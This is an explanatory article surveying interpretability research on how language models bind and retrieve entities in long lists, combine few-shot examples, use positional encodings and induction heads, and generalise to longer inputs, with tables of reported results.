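*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that cutting ten unrelated words from a copying prompt made little difference to the circuits. But the prompt had only one phrase to match, with or without those words. Ordinary text usually gets longer by mentioning more people and things, which gives the model more candidates to tell apart.

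Researchers study this with prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" To answer "Ann", a model must bind Ann to pie, meaning its activations must record which words belong together. Each clause is an entity group, and a prompt can list two groups or twenty.

### Retrieval by rank

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks the members of each group with a shared vector, called a binding ID. If a prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model adds one ID to the activations of "Alice" and "France" and another to those of "Bob" and "Thailand". To output where Bob lives, the model retrieves the country with Bob's ID.

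To test this, they estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over 500 prompts. They then added this difference to the activation of the first country and subtracted it from that of the second. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Making the same swap for the names as well restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same length had no effect.

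They also changed the position encodings so that the activations of the two names appeared to have swapped places, and the answers hardly changed. So once the model has written an ID, it doesn't need the token's position to use it. The ID could still come from the group's rank in the list.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found evidence that a mechanism seen in short prompts survives in long ones. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and then asked about one of them. In Llama-2-7B, they found a direction in activation space along which a box's position in the list increases. When they pushed the activation of the first box along this direction, the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and a larger push produced "map". The intervention was imprecise,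 since some increases in the push repeated an object or skipped one.

Adding filler such as "I will find out that" before the list tested whether the direction encodes rank or the token's index. The activation's value along the direction correlated strongly with rank and had almost no correlation with the length of the filler.

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced a position-specific circuit for the same kind of list in Llama-7B. Its 72 attention heads act at three places in the prompt. Heads at the box label's earlier mention in the list collect information about the clause. Heads at the label in the question work out the position of the right object, and heads at the last token pass that position to other heads, which fetch the object. On its own, the circuit answered 66% of prompts correctly, the same as the full model (guessing would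 give 14%).

Prakash and colleagues later called this kind of process a "lookback". Enouen and Galhotra (2026) explain in *Shifting Mechanisms* that the model first tags each possible answer with its rank, such as "third". The question then supplies a rank, and the model looks back for the answer with the matching tag.

The strongest evidence for this account covered very few groups. Feng and Steinhardt worked mainly with two and sometimes three, and the lookback study used two or three. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) point out that in the two studies with seven groups, rank alone didn't predict the models' behaviour well. This is compatible with the 72-head circuit's perfect score, which shows that those heads are enough to do the task as well as the model does, because the heads may carry information besides rank.

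### Three ways to find the same word

Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms. The positional mechanism stores the rank of the group the question is about and retrieves the answer from the group with that rank. The lexical mechanism stores the word in the question and retrieves the answer from the group that contains it. The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer word and follows it to retrieve that word.

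On an ordinary prompt, all three give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched activations between pairs of prompts like this one:

| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
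| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the residual stream at the last token of the counterfactual prompt into the same place in the original. They did this at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, when the stream contains the information needed to find "pie" but not yet "pie" itself. The model then applies that information to the original list:

| Mechanism | Information in the patch | New answer |
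|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The group with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | | tea |

One patch therefore gives a different answer for each mechanism.

A pointer to the answer is useful when the answer comes before the word given in the question. For "Who loves tea?", the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" in the list. Attention only reaches backwards, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, and searching for a name marked with "tea" would fail. Instead, the activation at "tea" in the list contains a pointer to "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, attention copies the pointer there from the earlier mention, and then to the last token, where the model uses it to find "Tim".

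Blocking attention in Gemma-2 2B supports this account. When the answer came first in its group, stopping the question's key word from attending to its earlier mention and the token after that mention cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came last, accuracy stayed at 90% even if the key word couldn't attend to any of the listed entities. The lexical mechanism doesn't require this attention because it needs only the word in the question.

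The reflexive result could also occur if the model had already retrieved "pie" by the patched layer, because the patch would then copy the answer itself. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual answer to "cod", which doesn't appear in the original list. The model didn't answer "cod" after the same patch, but it did after a patch one layer later. The patch at the earlier layer must therefore have contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original list.

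When the lexical or reflexive signal had no target in the original list, the model relied on rank alone. This casts doubt on an earlier test by Prakash and colleagues, who patched between lists with entirely different objects and boxes to show that the heads they studied carry position. A pointer to "computer" has no target in a list without a computer, so the test could reveal a positional signal but not a reflexive one.

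### The ends and the middle of a list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups and nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all nine models on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. They ran Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten tasks, which also included ones about laboratory experiments and Python dictionaries.

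In lists of 20, rank determined the answer almost completely when the patch pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it explained only about 20% of the answers in Gemma-2 2B, and the other models showed the same pattern. Many of the remaining answers came from nearby groups, such as the ninth or eleventh when the patch pointed to the tenth.

The other two mechanisms mattered most in the middle of the list. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer was the first word in its group, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when it was the last. The results were the same when each group had a randomly chosen phrasing, such as "is stored in" or "ended up in", so they don't depend on one template.

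The weakness in the middle probably arises because the model represents neighbouring ranks too similarly. Simple classifiers could easily identify the first and last groups from the activations but confused the middle ones, increasingly so as the number of groups grew.

A list of two groups has no middle, and a list of three has only one middle group, so the early experiments tested retrieval by rank mostly at the ends of the list, where it works best. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues increased the number of groups from 3 to 20, the effect of retrieval by rank on the middle groups declined steadily.

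The idea that models retrieve entities by rank alone is an artifact of short prompts. Rank still governs retrieval at both ends of a list of 20, but longer lists also require other mechanisms that are hardly visible in short ones.

The 20% comes from patches designed to make the mechanisms point to different answers, so it doesn't mean that models fail on the other 80% of questions about the middle of a list. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with one of the other two signals, the model consistently gave the answer both signals pointed to.

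### One formula for all three mechanisms

To test whether these mechanisms are enough to explain the models' answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined them in a formula. It gives each group i in the list a score Y_i, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the score of only one group. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so the positional mechanism also raises the scores of nearby groups. Its width σ depends on i_P. The weight w_lex has a separate value for each possible i_L, and w_ref has one for each possible i_R.

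A wider bell curve is also lower. Suppose w_pos is 10 and the lexical weight is 3. Near the end of the list, where σ might be 0.5, the positional mechanism adds 8.0 to the group it points to and 1.1 to each neighbour, so it easily outweighs the lexical mechanism. In the middle, where σ might be 3, it adds about 1.3 to the group it points to and about the same to each neighbour. It then barely separates neighbouring groups, and the lexical mechanism outweighs it.

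They fitted the formula to 8,000 probability distributions, one for each combination of i_P, i_L and i_R in a list of 20, and held back 30% for choosing settings and testing. Each distribution was an average over 150 patches. The table shows how similar the formula's predictions were to Gemma-2 2B's actual distributions on the music task. A value of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap.

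| Version of the formula | Answer is first in its group | Answer is second | Answer is third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with an exact rank | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Blurred rank only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact rank only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

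The paper's claim of 95% agreement comes from the average similarity of 0.95. That figure compares averaged distributions, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. On a second task and in Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity was between 0.92 and 0.95.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that exact rank does worse than giving every group the same probability. That comparison is harsh because exact rank puts all its probability on one group and gets no credit for a near miss. Allowing the positional signal to be blurred raises the similarity to between 0.69 and 0.84 without adding any other mechanism. The earlier account was therefore wrong about how precise the positional signal is and about it being the only signal.

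The formula describes what the mechanisms do without identifying the attention heads that implement them. The patches replace the whole residual stream at the last token, so the three signals could come from separate heads or from the same ones.

### More groups or more tokens?

A list of 20 groups also has more tokens than a list of three, so length might explain the change. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences to lists of 3 to 19 groups until they were as long as a list of 20. The padded lists behaved much like unpadded lists with the same number of groups, rather than like the list of 20, as they should have if length were the cause.

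But a list of 20 groups has only a few hundred tokens. A harder test, run on Gemma-2 2B with the boxes task, added up to 500 tokens of filler between each pair of neighbouring groups, as in "Ann loves ale, this is a known fact, Joe loves jam". This brought the prompts to about 10,000 tokens.

The balance between the mechanisms stayed about the same as the prompt grew to ten times its original length. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and answers at or near the positional mechanism's group became somewhat more common. The positional signal also became less precise, and at 10,000 tokens it carried almost no information about the first half of the list, except for the first group.

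Adding groups clearly changes the balance among the three mechanisms within a few hundred tokens, while adding filler changes it only when there is a lot of it. All three mechanisms still operate in longer text, but weights fitted on compact lists may not be accurate there.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents. The filler contains no other people or objects, so real documents should be even harder.

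Another experiment shows that filler can weaken a stored binding even when there are only two entities. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), each entity had its own colours. From the activations at one entity's token, researchers could read that entity's colours only slightly better than the other's, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The paper concludes that models reread a binding from its source when they need it, which fits the lookback account.

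### Models that encode position differently

All nine of these models use rotary position encoding in every layer. This method rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that attention can take distance into account. Some newer models vary the encoding between layers or leave it out of some of them. Enouen and Galhotra repeated the patching experiment on 22 models, nine of which are such hybrids, with lists of 20 groups and 29,000 pairs of prompts per model. These are the results for five of them, as percentages of all answers:

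| Model | Position encoding | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Other answer | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same in every layer | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Same in every layer | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 |
| Command R7B | Hybrid | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 30.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-4 31B | Hybrid | 21.2 | 26.9 | 29.3 | 15.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-4 2B | Hybrid | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |

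The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three mechanisms in all 13 models with uniform encoding and in none of the hybrids. The two groups are close at the boundary, as Llama-3.1 8B and Command R7B show. But the "other" column, which averages 31% for the uniform models and 21% for the hybrids, probably includes near misses by the positional mechanism. Counting those as positional would probably widen the gap between the groups.

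Because the two groups also differ in training data and design, Enouen and Galhotra compared three models with 665 million parameters and the same training settings. In the first, every layer can attend to the whole prompt and uses rotary encoding. In the second, half the layers can attend only to a window of 128 tokens. The third has the same windows, but its other layers have no position encoding. On the boxes task, the positional mechanism accounted for 17.6% of answers in the first model, 19.4% in the second and 10.0% in the third, so removing the encoding seems to matter more than adding the windows.

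The third model also represents rank less clearly. A simple classifier could identify a box's rank among 20 with 95% accuracy in the first model, 92% in the second and 83% in the third. It could identify the object in the box about 99% of the time in all three.

These differences may affect what the models can do with long text. On prompts of about 16,000 tokens, Enouen and Galhotra compared tasks that required several pieces of information with one that required choosing between four similar labels:

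| Task | Uniform encoding | Windows, encoding everywhere | Windows, encoding only inside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return every value stored under a label | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Choose between four labels with no words in common | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Choose between four labels that share two of their four words | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |

They attribute this trade-off to the shift from positional to lexical retrieval, which helps the model find relevant content but makes it more likely to confuse similar labels. The mixture of mechanisms can't be the whole explanation, because the second model relies on rank at least as much as the first, yet it also does worse at choosing between labels. To use rank, a model must first work out which label the question refers to, and similar labels should make that step harder too.

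### Circuits for prompts with several examples

A prompt can grow by listing more facts or by adding worked examples of a task. For instance, a few-shot prompt might pair "France" with "Paris" and "Japan" with "Tokyo", then end with "Canada". Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, studied how Gemma-2 2B combines such examples on five tasks.

They used position-level circuits, whose nodes are parts of the prompt instead of model components. Each example's input and output are separate nodes, and so are the separators. An edge lets one part attend to another in every head and layer. To ablate an edge, they replaced the keys and values that pass along it with those from a prompt of random words.

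Edges in these circuits are defined by rules such as "from every output to the last separator", so the same description works for any number of examples, unlike a schema with a fixed number of spans.

The simplest circuit processes each example separately. Every input sends information to its own output, and the last separator collects information from all the outputs and from the final question. On some tasks this was nowhere near enough, and the researchers had to add edges between examples. These are the accuracies with ten examples:

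| Task | Full model | Examples processed separately | With selected edges between examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | not needed |

Bakalova and colleagues tested what the edges carry by replacing their contents with activations from other prompts. On the edges from the outputs to the last separator, activations from other correct country–capital pairs did no harm, so the specific names didn't matter. Activations from mismatched pairs, such as Canada and Beijing, ruined performance. These edges therefore carry the relation between input and output. The athlete task was an exception, because the model needed only the information that the examples paired people with sports, even if the pairs were wrong.

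The edges between examples mostly carry information about categories. In the country–capital task, edges between inputs indicate that the inputs are countries, and edges between outputs indicate that the outputs are capitals. This happens mainly in the lower half of the model, before the last separator combines the examples. The last separator doesn't give more weight to examples that resemble the question. Replacing the queries or keys that direct its attention with those from other valid prompts had no clear effect.

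A circuit that works on ordinary examples can fail on harder ones even when the prompt contains the same number of examples. Verbs such as "put" have the same form in the present and past tense, so they could be examples of either changing the tense or copying. With seven such verbs among ten examples, the full model still scored 95%, but the circuit for ordinary verbs fell to 68%. A larger circuit, with edges to and from the separators, reached 90%. Accuracy depended on the signals for the three unambiguous verbs containing information about the other seven. It fell to 46% when the researchers replaced those signals with ones from a prompt without ambiguous verbs.

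Bakalova and colleagues also varied the number of examples. They chose each circuit using prompts with three and ten examples, so prompts with one, five or seven test whether the same rules still work. The table gives the circuit's accuracy as a share of the full model's:

| Task | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 7 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 58% | 88% | 78% | 84% | 91% |
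| Capitalising a word | 138% | 92% | 93% | 93% | 98% |
| Present to past tense | 50% | 97% | 81% | 93% | 95% |
| Athlete to sport | 85% | 97% | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| Copying a word | 92% | 91% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

The circuits mostly still work with three or more examples, although two are clearly weaker at five. Each task had only 100 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. The circuits are least reliable with a single example, partly because they leave out the separators. On the past-tense task, removing all edges through the earlier separators lowered the full model's accuracy from 62% to 41% with one example, but only from 99% to 92% with ten. Part of the computation can therefore matter much more in short prompts than in long ones.

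Too few examples can also hide the difference between two rules. For capitalisation, Bakalova and colleagues compared a circuit in which each output receives information from all earlier outputs with one that connects only neighbouring examples. With three examples, the second circuit omits only one connection between outputs, from the first to the third, and both circuits scored 81% in the larger Gemma-2 9B. With ten examples, the first circuit scored 97% and the second 82%.

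## What lets a mechanism work at any position or length?

To follow a rule such as "from every output to the last separator" in prompts of any length, a model must be able to recognise the right tokens wherever they occur. The model applies the same weights at every token, so it can treat two tokens differently only if they differ in content, in positional encoding or in the earlier tokens they can attend to.

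A model without positional encoding can still estimate position if the tokens it reads differ. If it reads only "a a a a", each head averages identical vectors, so all four positions end up with the same activations. If a special start token comes first, a head that attends equally to everything so far gives that token a weight of 1/2 at the second token, 1/3 at the third and so on. Later layers can use this weight to estimate the position. The estimate gets worse further into the sequence, where the weights are closer together. At tokens 100 and 101, they differ by only about 0.0001.

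### Absolute and rotary encodings

GPT-2 small adds a learned vector p_i to the token's own vector e_i. If M combines a first-layer head's query and key matrices, and we ignore normalisation, the head's score for attending from token i to token j is

(e_i + p_i)ᵀ M (e_j + p_j) = e_iᵀMe_j + e_iᵀMp_j + p_iᵀMe_j + p_iᵀMp_j

The first term compares the two words and the last compares the two positions. A duplicate-token head can rely on the first term, while a head that always attends one token back can rely on the last. But the formula doesn't force the score from token 107 to token 106 to equal the score from token 7 to token 6, so the model has to learn "one token back" separately at each index. It also has no trained vector for an index that didn't appear in training.

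Rotary encoding builds distance into the score by rotating queries and keys instead of adding a vector. If R_m is the rotation for position m, by an angle proportional to m, the score between a query at m and a key at n is

(R_m q)ᵀ(R_n k) = qᵀ R_mᵀ R_n k = qᵀ R_(n−m) k

The last step works because transposing a rotation reverses it. For example, with a rotation of 10° per token, a query at token 7 turns by 70° and a key at token 4 by 40°, a difference of 30°. At tokens 107 and 104, they turn by 1,070° and 1,040°, so the difference is still 30° and the score is the same.

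A head splits its queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair at its own speed. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) gives the angle per token for pair j as b^(−2j/d), where d is the number of coordinates in each query or key and b is a constant such as 10,000. With d = 64 and b = 10,000, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 47,000. The head can use the fast pairs to distinguish one token back from two, and the slow pairs to distinguish nearby text from distant text.

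This doesn't guarantee a position-general mechanism. For a given query and key, the score depends only on distance, but in later layers the query and key can contain information about position, such as the weight on the start token. A prompt longer than any training text also produces angles that the slow pairs never reached in training.

### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism that can work at any position is the induction circuit, which completes "A B … A" with "B". Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, describe it as two heads in different layers. Suppose A and B are tokens 3 and 4, and A occurs again at token 20:

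| Step | Where | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Token 4 | Attends to token 3 and adds "the token before me was A" to the stream |
| Induction head, matching | Token 20 | Compares its own token, A, with these notes and finds the match at token 4 |
| Induction head, copying | Token 20 | Copies "B" from token 4, which raises the logit of "B" |

The induction head's match depends only on content, so it works whether the copies are 17 tokens apart or 1,700. The previous-token head uses position, but only to attend one token back. If that head fails beyond a certain index, the circuit fails there too, even though the induction head has no such limit.

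But if A always recurred exactly 17 tokens later in the training data, the model could instead learn a single head that looks 16 tokens back.

Longer contexts also dilute attention, regardless of how positions are encoded. Suppose the matching token's attention score is 8 higher than every other token's. With 100 tokens to choose from, the match gets 97% of the attention. With 10,000, it gets 23%, because the many small weights on other tokens add up.

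### How attention heads use position

One can separate a head's preference for position from its preference for content. If a key is the sum of a positional part and a content part, the exponential in the softmax turns that sum into a product:

weight on token i = pos_i · content_i / Σ_j pos_j · content_j

The values pos_i form the head's positional kernel. In the first layer, this is the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same. Suppose a kernel gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the last three tokens, and a matching token has a content factor of 20 while all others have 1. A match three tokens back then gets 69% of the attention, while a match further back, where the kernel is 0.001, gets 2%.

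The heads in GPT-2 small's first layer have three kinds of positional kernel. Some heads, such as L0H7, attend to a few recent tokens. Others, such as L0H9, have a kernel that declines slowly with distance, and L0H5 attends almost evenly to the whole text. The kernels keep about the same shape for different queries, and the local ones shift along with the current token. This is good evidence that the model has learned to use distance, even though its positional encoding is absolute.

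The kernels also show how much a head's matching depends on distance. L0H1 and L0H10, the first-layer duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit, attend more to nearby copies. But at least one of them must have matched random tokens 100 positions apart in Wang and colleagues' test, so a strong match can outweigh the decline with distance. The induction heads L5H0, L5H1 and L5H5 have nearly uniform kernels, as expected of heads that search the whole text.

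Kernels are a rougher guide in later layers, where the model may have computed its own measures of position. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda tested whether GPT-2 small represents the current word's place in a sequence of words. Each prompt had the same opening of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. Nanda trained a linear classifier on the residual stream after layer 3, at the last token of each word, to predict the word's place among the seven.

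Among tokens with the same index, the classifier's guesses were still strongly skewed towards the right word number, so it wasn't relying only on the index. It did well on the first few words and much worse on later ones. Nanda suspects that heads count from an anchor such as a full stop, giving it a score of 3 and each token that starts a word a score of 1. The share of attention on words would then rise from 12% to 21% between the first word and the second, but only from 45% to 49% between the sixth and the seventh, making later words harder to tell apart.

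Nanda spent only an afternoon on this and points out several gaps. Index and word number were correlated in the data, and the classifier may have relied on whether a token begins with a space, which marks a one-token word. The test also doesn't show that the model uses the information. The IOI experiments are better evidence of use, because position signals from prompts with longer openings worked just as well in the original prompts.

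### When an idealised learner generalises

A model that solves a task on short inputs may have learned a rule that works at any length or one that works only up to the training length. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved under what conditions an idealised learner finds the general rule. They consider transformers with learned absolute positional encodings or no positional encodings.

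For each n, the learner chooses a transformer with room for n tokens that does the task perfectly on every input of up to n/2 tokens. Among those, it picks one that is close to the simplest. The complexity measure adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and a penalty on attention that depends on position:

Σ_j |p_1ᵀ M p_j|², summed over all heads

The penalty discourages a head from attending to distant tokens based on position alone, which matters for pairs of positions that never occur together in training. Ordinary training has no such penalty, but Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialisation has a similar effect in wide models.

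The theorem also assumes that inputs can start at any available position and that the model's positional terms depend only on distances. It therefore assumes that the algorithm is the same at every starting position, and it describes when the algorithm also extends to longer inputs.

The learner is guaranteed to generalise if a single "limit transformer", an idealised model with unlimited room, can do the task at every length while using position in only two ways. Its positional encodings may repeat with a fixed period, which lets it tell odd positions from even ones, and its heads may respond to exact distances up to a fixed maximum. For such a task, there is some length N₀ beyond which every transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs that fit, including those twice as long as its training inputs.

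The proof's limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one fails at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all those failures, only correct algorithms remain. The proof also assumes a transformer that multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which standard transformers don't do. This scaling prevents the dilution described above. A token whose unscaled score is 2 higher than all others gets 99% of the attention among 100 tokens and 99.99% among 10,000.

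An induction circuit can copy a string in which no token repeats, so this task meets the conditions. The previous-token head looks back one position, and the induction head matches tokens without using position. Copying arbitrary strings doesn't meet the conditions, because tokens can repeat. In "lamp river coat lamp stone", either "river" or "stone" could follow "lamp", so matching one token isn't enough. A head could instead look back by the length of the string, but that length has no fixed maximum.

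Huang and colleagues prove the limit by imagining that Alice sees the first half of an input and Bob the second. For any limit transformer that meets the conditions, Alice can tell Bob all he needs in C · log N bits, where N is the length of each half and C is a constant. With a base-2 logarithm, doubling the length adds only C bits. But copying a random string twice as long requires twice as much information, so the message is too short to carry a long enough string. They use a similar argument for addition with any number of digits.

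Researchers use C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, to find out which tasks qualify. For example, to check whether a string contains "ab", a program marks each "b" that comes right after an "a", counts the marks and checks for at least one. If a task has a C-RASP program that uses only periodic positions and bounded distances, a suitable limit transformer exists. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP a central tool and describes an extension, C\*-RASP, with the same kind of guarantees. The learning models used with these languages can let the vocabulary grow with the length of the input. This matters for copying strings without repeated tokens, because they can't be longer than the vocabulary.

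The predictions were accurate for small models trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of 101 to 150. The models generalised on the 13 of 17 simple formal languages that have suitable programs, and failed on the other four. One failure was in recognising strings whose last symbol other than "e" is "b". Any number of "e"s can follow that symbol, so the model has to find it at an unlimited distance. Huang and colleagues chose training settings that worked on lengths up to 100, so the results test moderate extrapolation under favourable settings.

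### How long must the training inputs be?

The theorem says that N₀ exists but not how large it is. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first estimates for limit transformers with one or two layers. Their argument replaces each long input x with a short one, z, that has nearly the same effect on the model. If two models f and g agree on short inputs, then

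f(x) ≈ f(z) ≈ g(z) ≈ g(x)

so they also agree on long ones. For a one-layer model, z needs roughly the same proportions of each token as x. In the main term of that bound, halving the permitted error quadruples the required length, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 64. These are upper limits, so much shorter inputs may be enough in practice.

They also trained two-layer models on a generalised induction task, in which the model has to match the last k tokens instead of one. The error levelled off as the test inputs got longer. The plateau was lower after training on longer inputs, and higher when k or the vocabulary was larger. Induction from a longer context therefore seems to need longer training texts.

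Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that there can be no general formula for the required training length. For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, they construct a two-layer C-RASP program that accepts only strings encoding a solution. If the equation has no solution, the program behaves exactly like one that rejects everything. With a formula for the required training length, we could determine whether any such equation has a solution by checking a limited number of strings, but mathematicians have known for decades that no algorithm can do this for all equations.

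If the model also rounds numbers to a fixed precision inside attention, a formula for the required length does exist, but that length can grow exponentially with the size of the model. For example, there can be a small model that accepts a string only if it contains at least 2²⁰ copies of "a". A training set of every string up to a million tokens long would contain no string that this model accepts.

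Izzo and colleagues' bounds don't contradict this, because they assume that small changes inside the model have limited effects, which rules out the sharp thresholds these programs need. Yang and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why models in experiments only ever generalise partially to longer inputs, from 50 tokens to 150 or from 40 to 500. But those results concern the hardest tasks that a model of a given size can represent. Tasks like induction have very short programs, so when models fail on them, the training method is a more likely cause.

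### Addition at fixed positions

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a solution that depends heavily on the prompt's format. They trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on sums such as "54321+77779=132100". Every number has five digits and every answer six, so each digit place always has the same index.

The model does nothing useful until the equals sign. From there, the heads move through the pairs of digits from left to right, one step per token. To predict the third digit of the answer above, one head reads the thousands, 4 and 7, whose sum ends in 1. Another reads the hundreds, 3 and 7, which produce a carry. The MLP block combines the 1 and the carry into 2. The remaining head reads the tens, because a carry from the tens would affect this digit if the hundreds added up to 9.

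The model's carry mechanism covers only two lower pairs of digits, so the model fails when a carry has to travel further. In 445 + 555, the carry from the units has to pass through the tens and hundreds, which each add up to 9, before it reaches the thousands. The model also uses slightly different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits of the answer.

Larger models can learn to handle long carries. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 models with mostly two or three layers and included many such sums in the training data. Of these models, 29 made fewer than 10 mistakes in a million questions. Their analysis suggests that the models label each pair of digits 1 if it produces a carry, 0 if it can't, and U if it adds up to 9, and then combine the labels:

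TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise

For 555 + 446, the labels are U, U and 1. Combining the first two gives U, and combining that with the last gives 1, so the answer starts with 1. The same rule works for any number of digits.

The circuits are still position-specific. In a 5-digit model, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of 152 nodes, each tied to a token position, and replaced the rest with averages. The circuit retained 94% of the model's accuracy, while a random set of the same size retained none. Under a harsher ablation, the circuit retained 62%.

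They found the same set of sub-tasks in all 27 accurate models that do addition, though they searched for those sub-tasks in particular. The models handle numbers of different lengths, but each was trained on only one length. The shared sub-tasks show that training tends to arrive at the same algorithm, but they don't show that a 5-digit model could add 6-digit numbers. Huang and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect that it could, because their guarantee doesn't cover adding numbers of arbitrary length.

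### A shortcut to the first line

A model can also learn a position-tied rule first and a more general one later. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs. A program might contain b=8, q=b and z=q among unrelated lines, and end with a query for z. To answer 8, the model has to follow the chain back through q and b.

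Accuracy rose in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, the model had learned only that the answer is a digit, and it got about 12% of the programs right. Accuracy then jumped to 56% when the model began giving the number on the first line or, less reliably, the second. This worked because the generated programs tended to start long chains near the top. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy was above 90%. Much later, the model learned to follow chains, and its accuracy eventually passed 99.9%.

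Wu, Geiger and Millière traced the general mechanism by changing the number at the start of a chain and patching the resulting activations into the original run. They chose which tokens to patch by their role in the chain rather than their index. The number moves along the right-hand sides of the relevant lines, mostly in layers 6 to 9. Head L8H3 helps with both the second and third steps, so it does similar work at different tokens and different points in the chain.

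The model never lost its first-line shortcut, although the second-line one disappeared. When the answer is on the first line of a program with a chain of two or more steps, the number still goes straight to the last token after the first layer, without passing through the chain. Patching that token changed the answer more than 80% of the time throughout training. The model therefore uses one route for line 1 and another for the rest, even though its 99.9% accuracy at every line would normally suggest a single general mechanism.

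The model uses rotary encoding, which encodes relative distances, but it still learned a shortcut tied to an absolute position. The first line is easy to recognise because nothing comes before it.

### Running the same layers repeatedly

The chains in these programs have at most four steps, and each step uses some of the model's layers. A much longer chain would probably need more layers, however well the mechanism generalises across positions. A looped transformer avoids this limit by running the same few layers as many times as needed.

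In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined two kinds of looped transformer, both with three layers and no positional encoding. In one task, the input is an entity followed by a list of relations, like "Ann, mother, employer" for the employer of Ann's mother. The models were trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens.

The first kind keeps the current entity at the last token. On each loop, attention from that token moves one relation further along the list, and the model updates the entity. The activations at each relation token encode whether the model has already used that relation, and the model uses this to select the next one. Liang and colleagues estimated the difference between "unused" and "used" activations at positions 5 to 11 and tested it at position 14 of longer inputs. Removing the difference, so that the relation looked used, cut the accuracy of that step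 to 9.4%. Adding it back restored accuracy to the normal level of 93.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect.

The second kind of mechanism passes the entity from one relation token to the next, and it too needs the activation to be in the right state. After extra loops, Liang and colleagues could still read the correct entity from an old activation 97% of the time, but the model could hardly use that activation for the next step. Adding a single direction to the activation made it usable again, including at positions beyond the training length.

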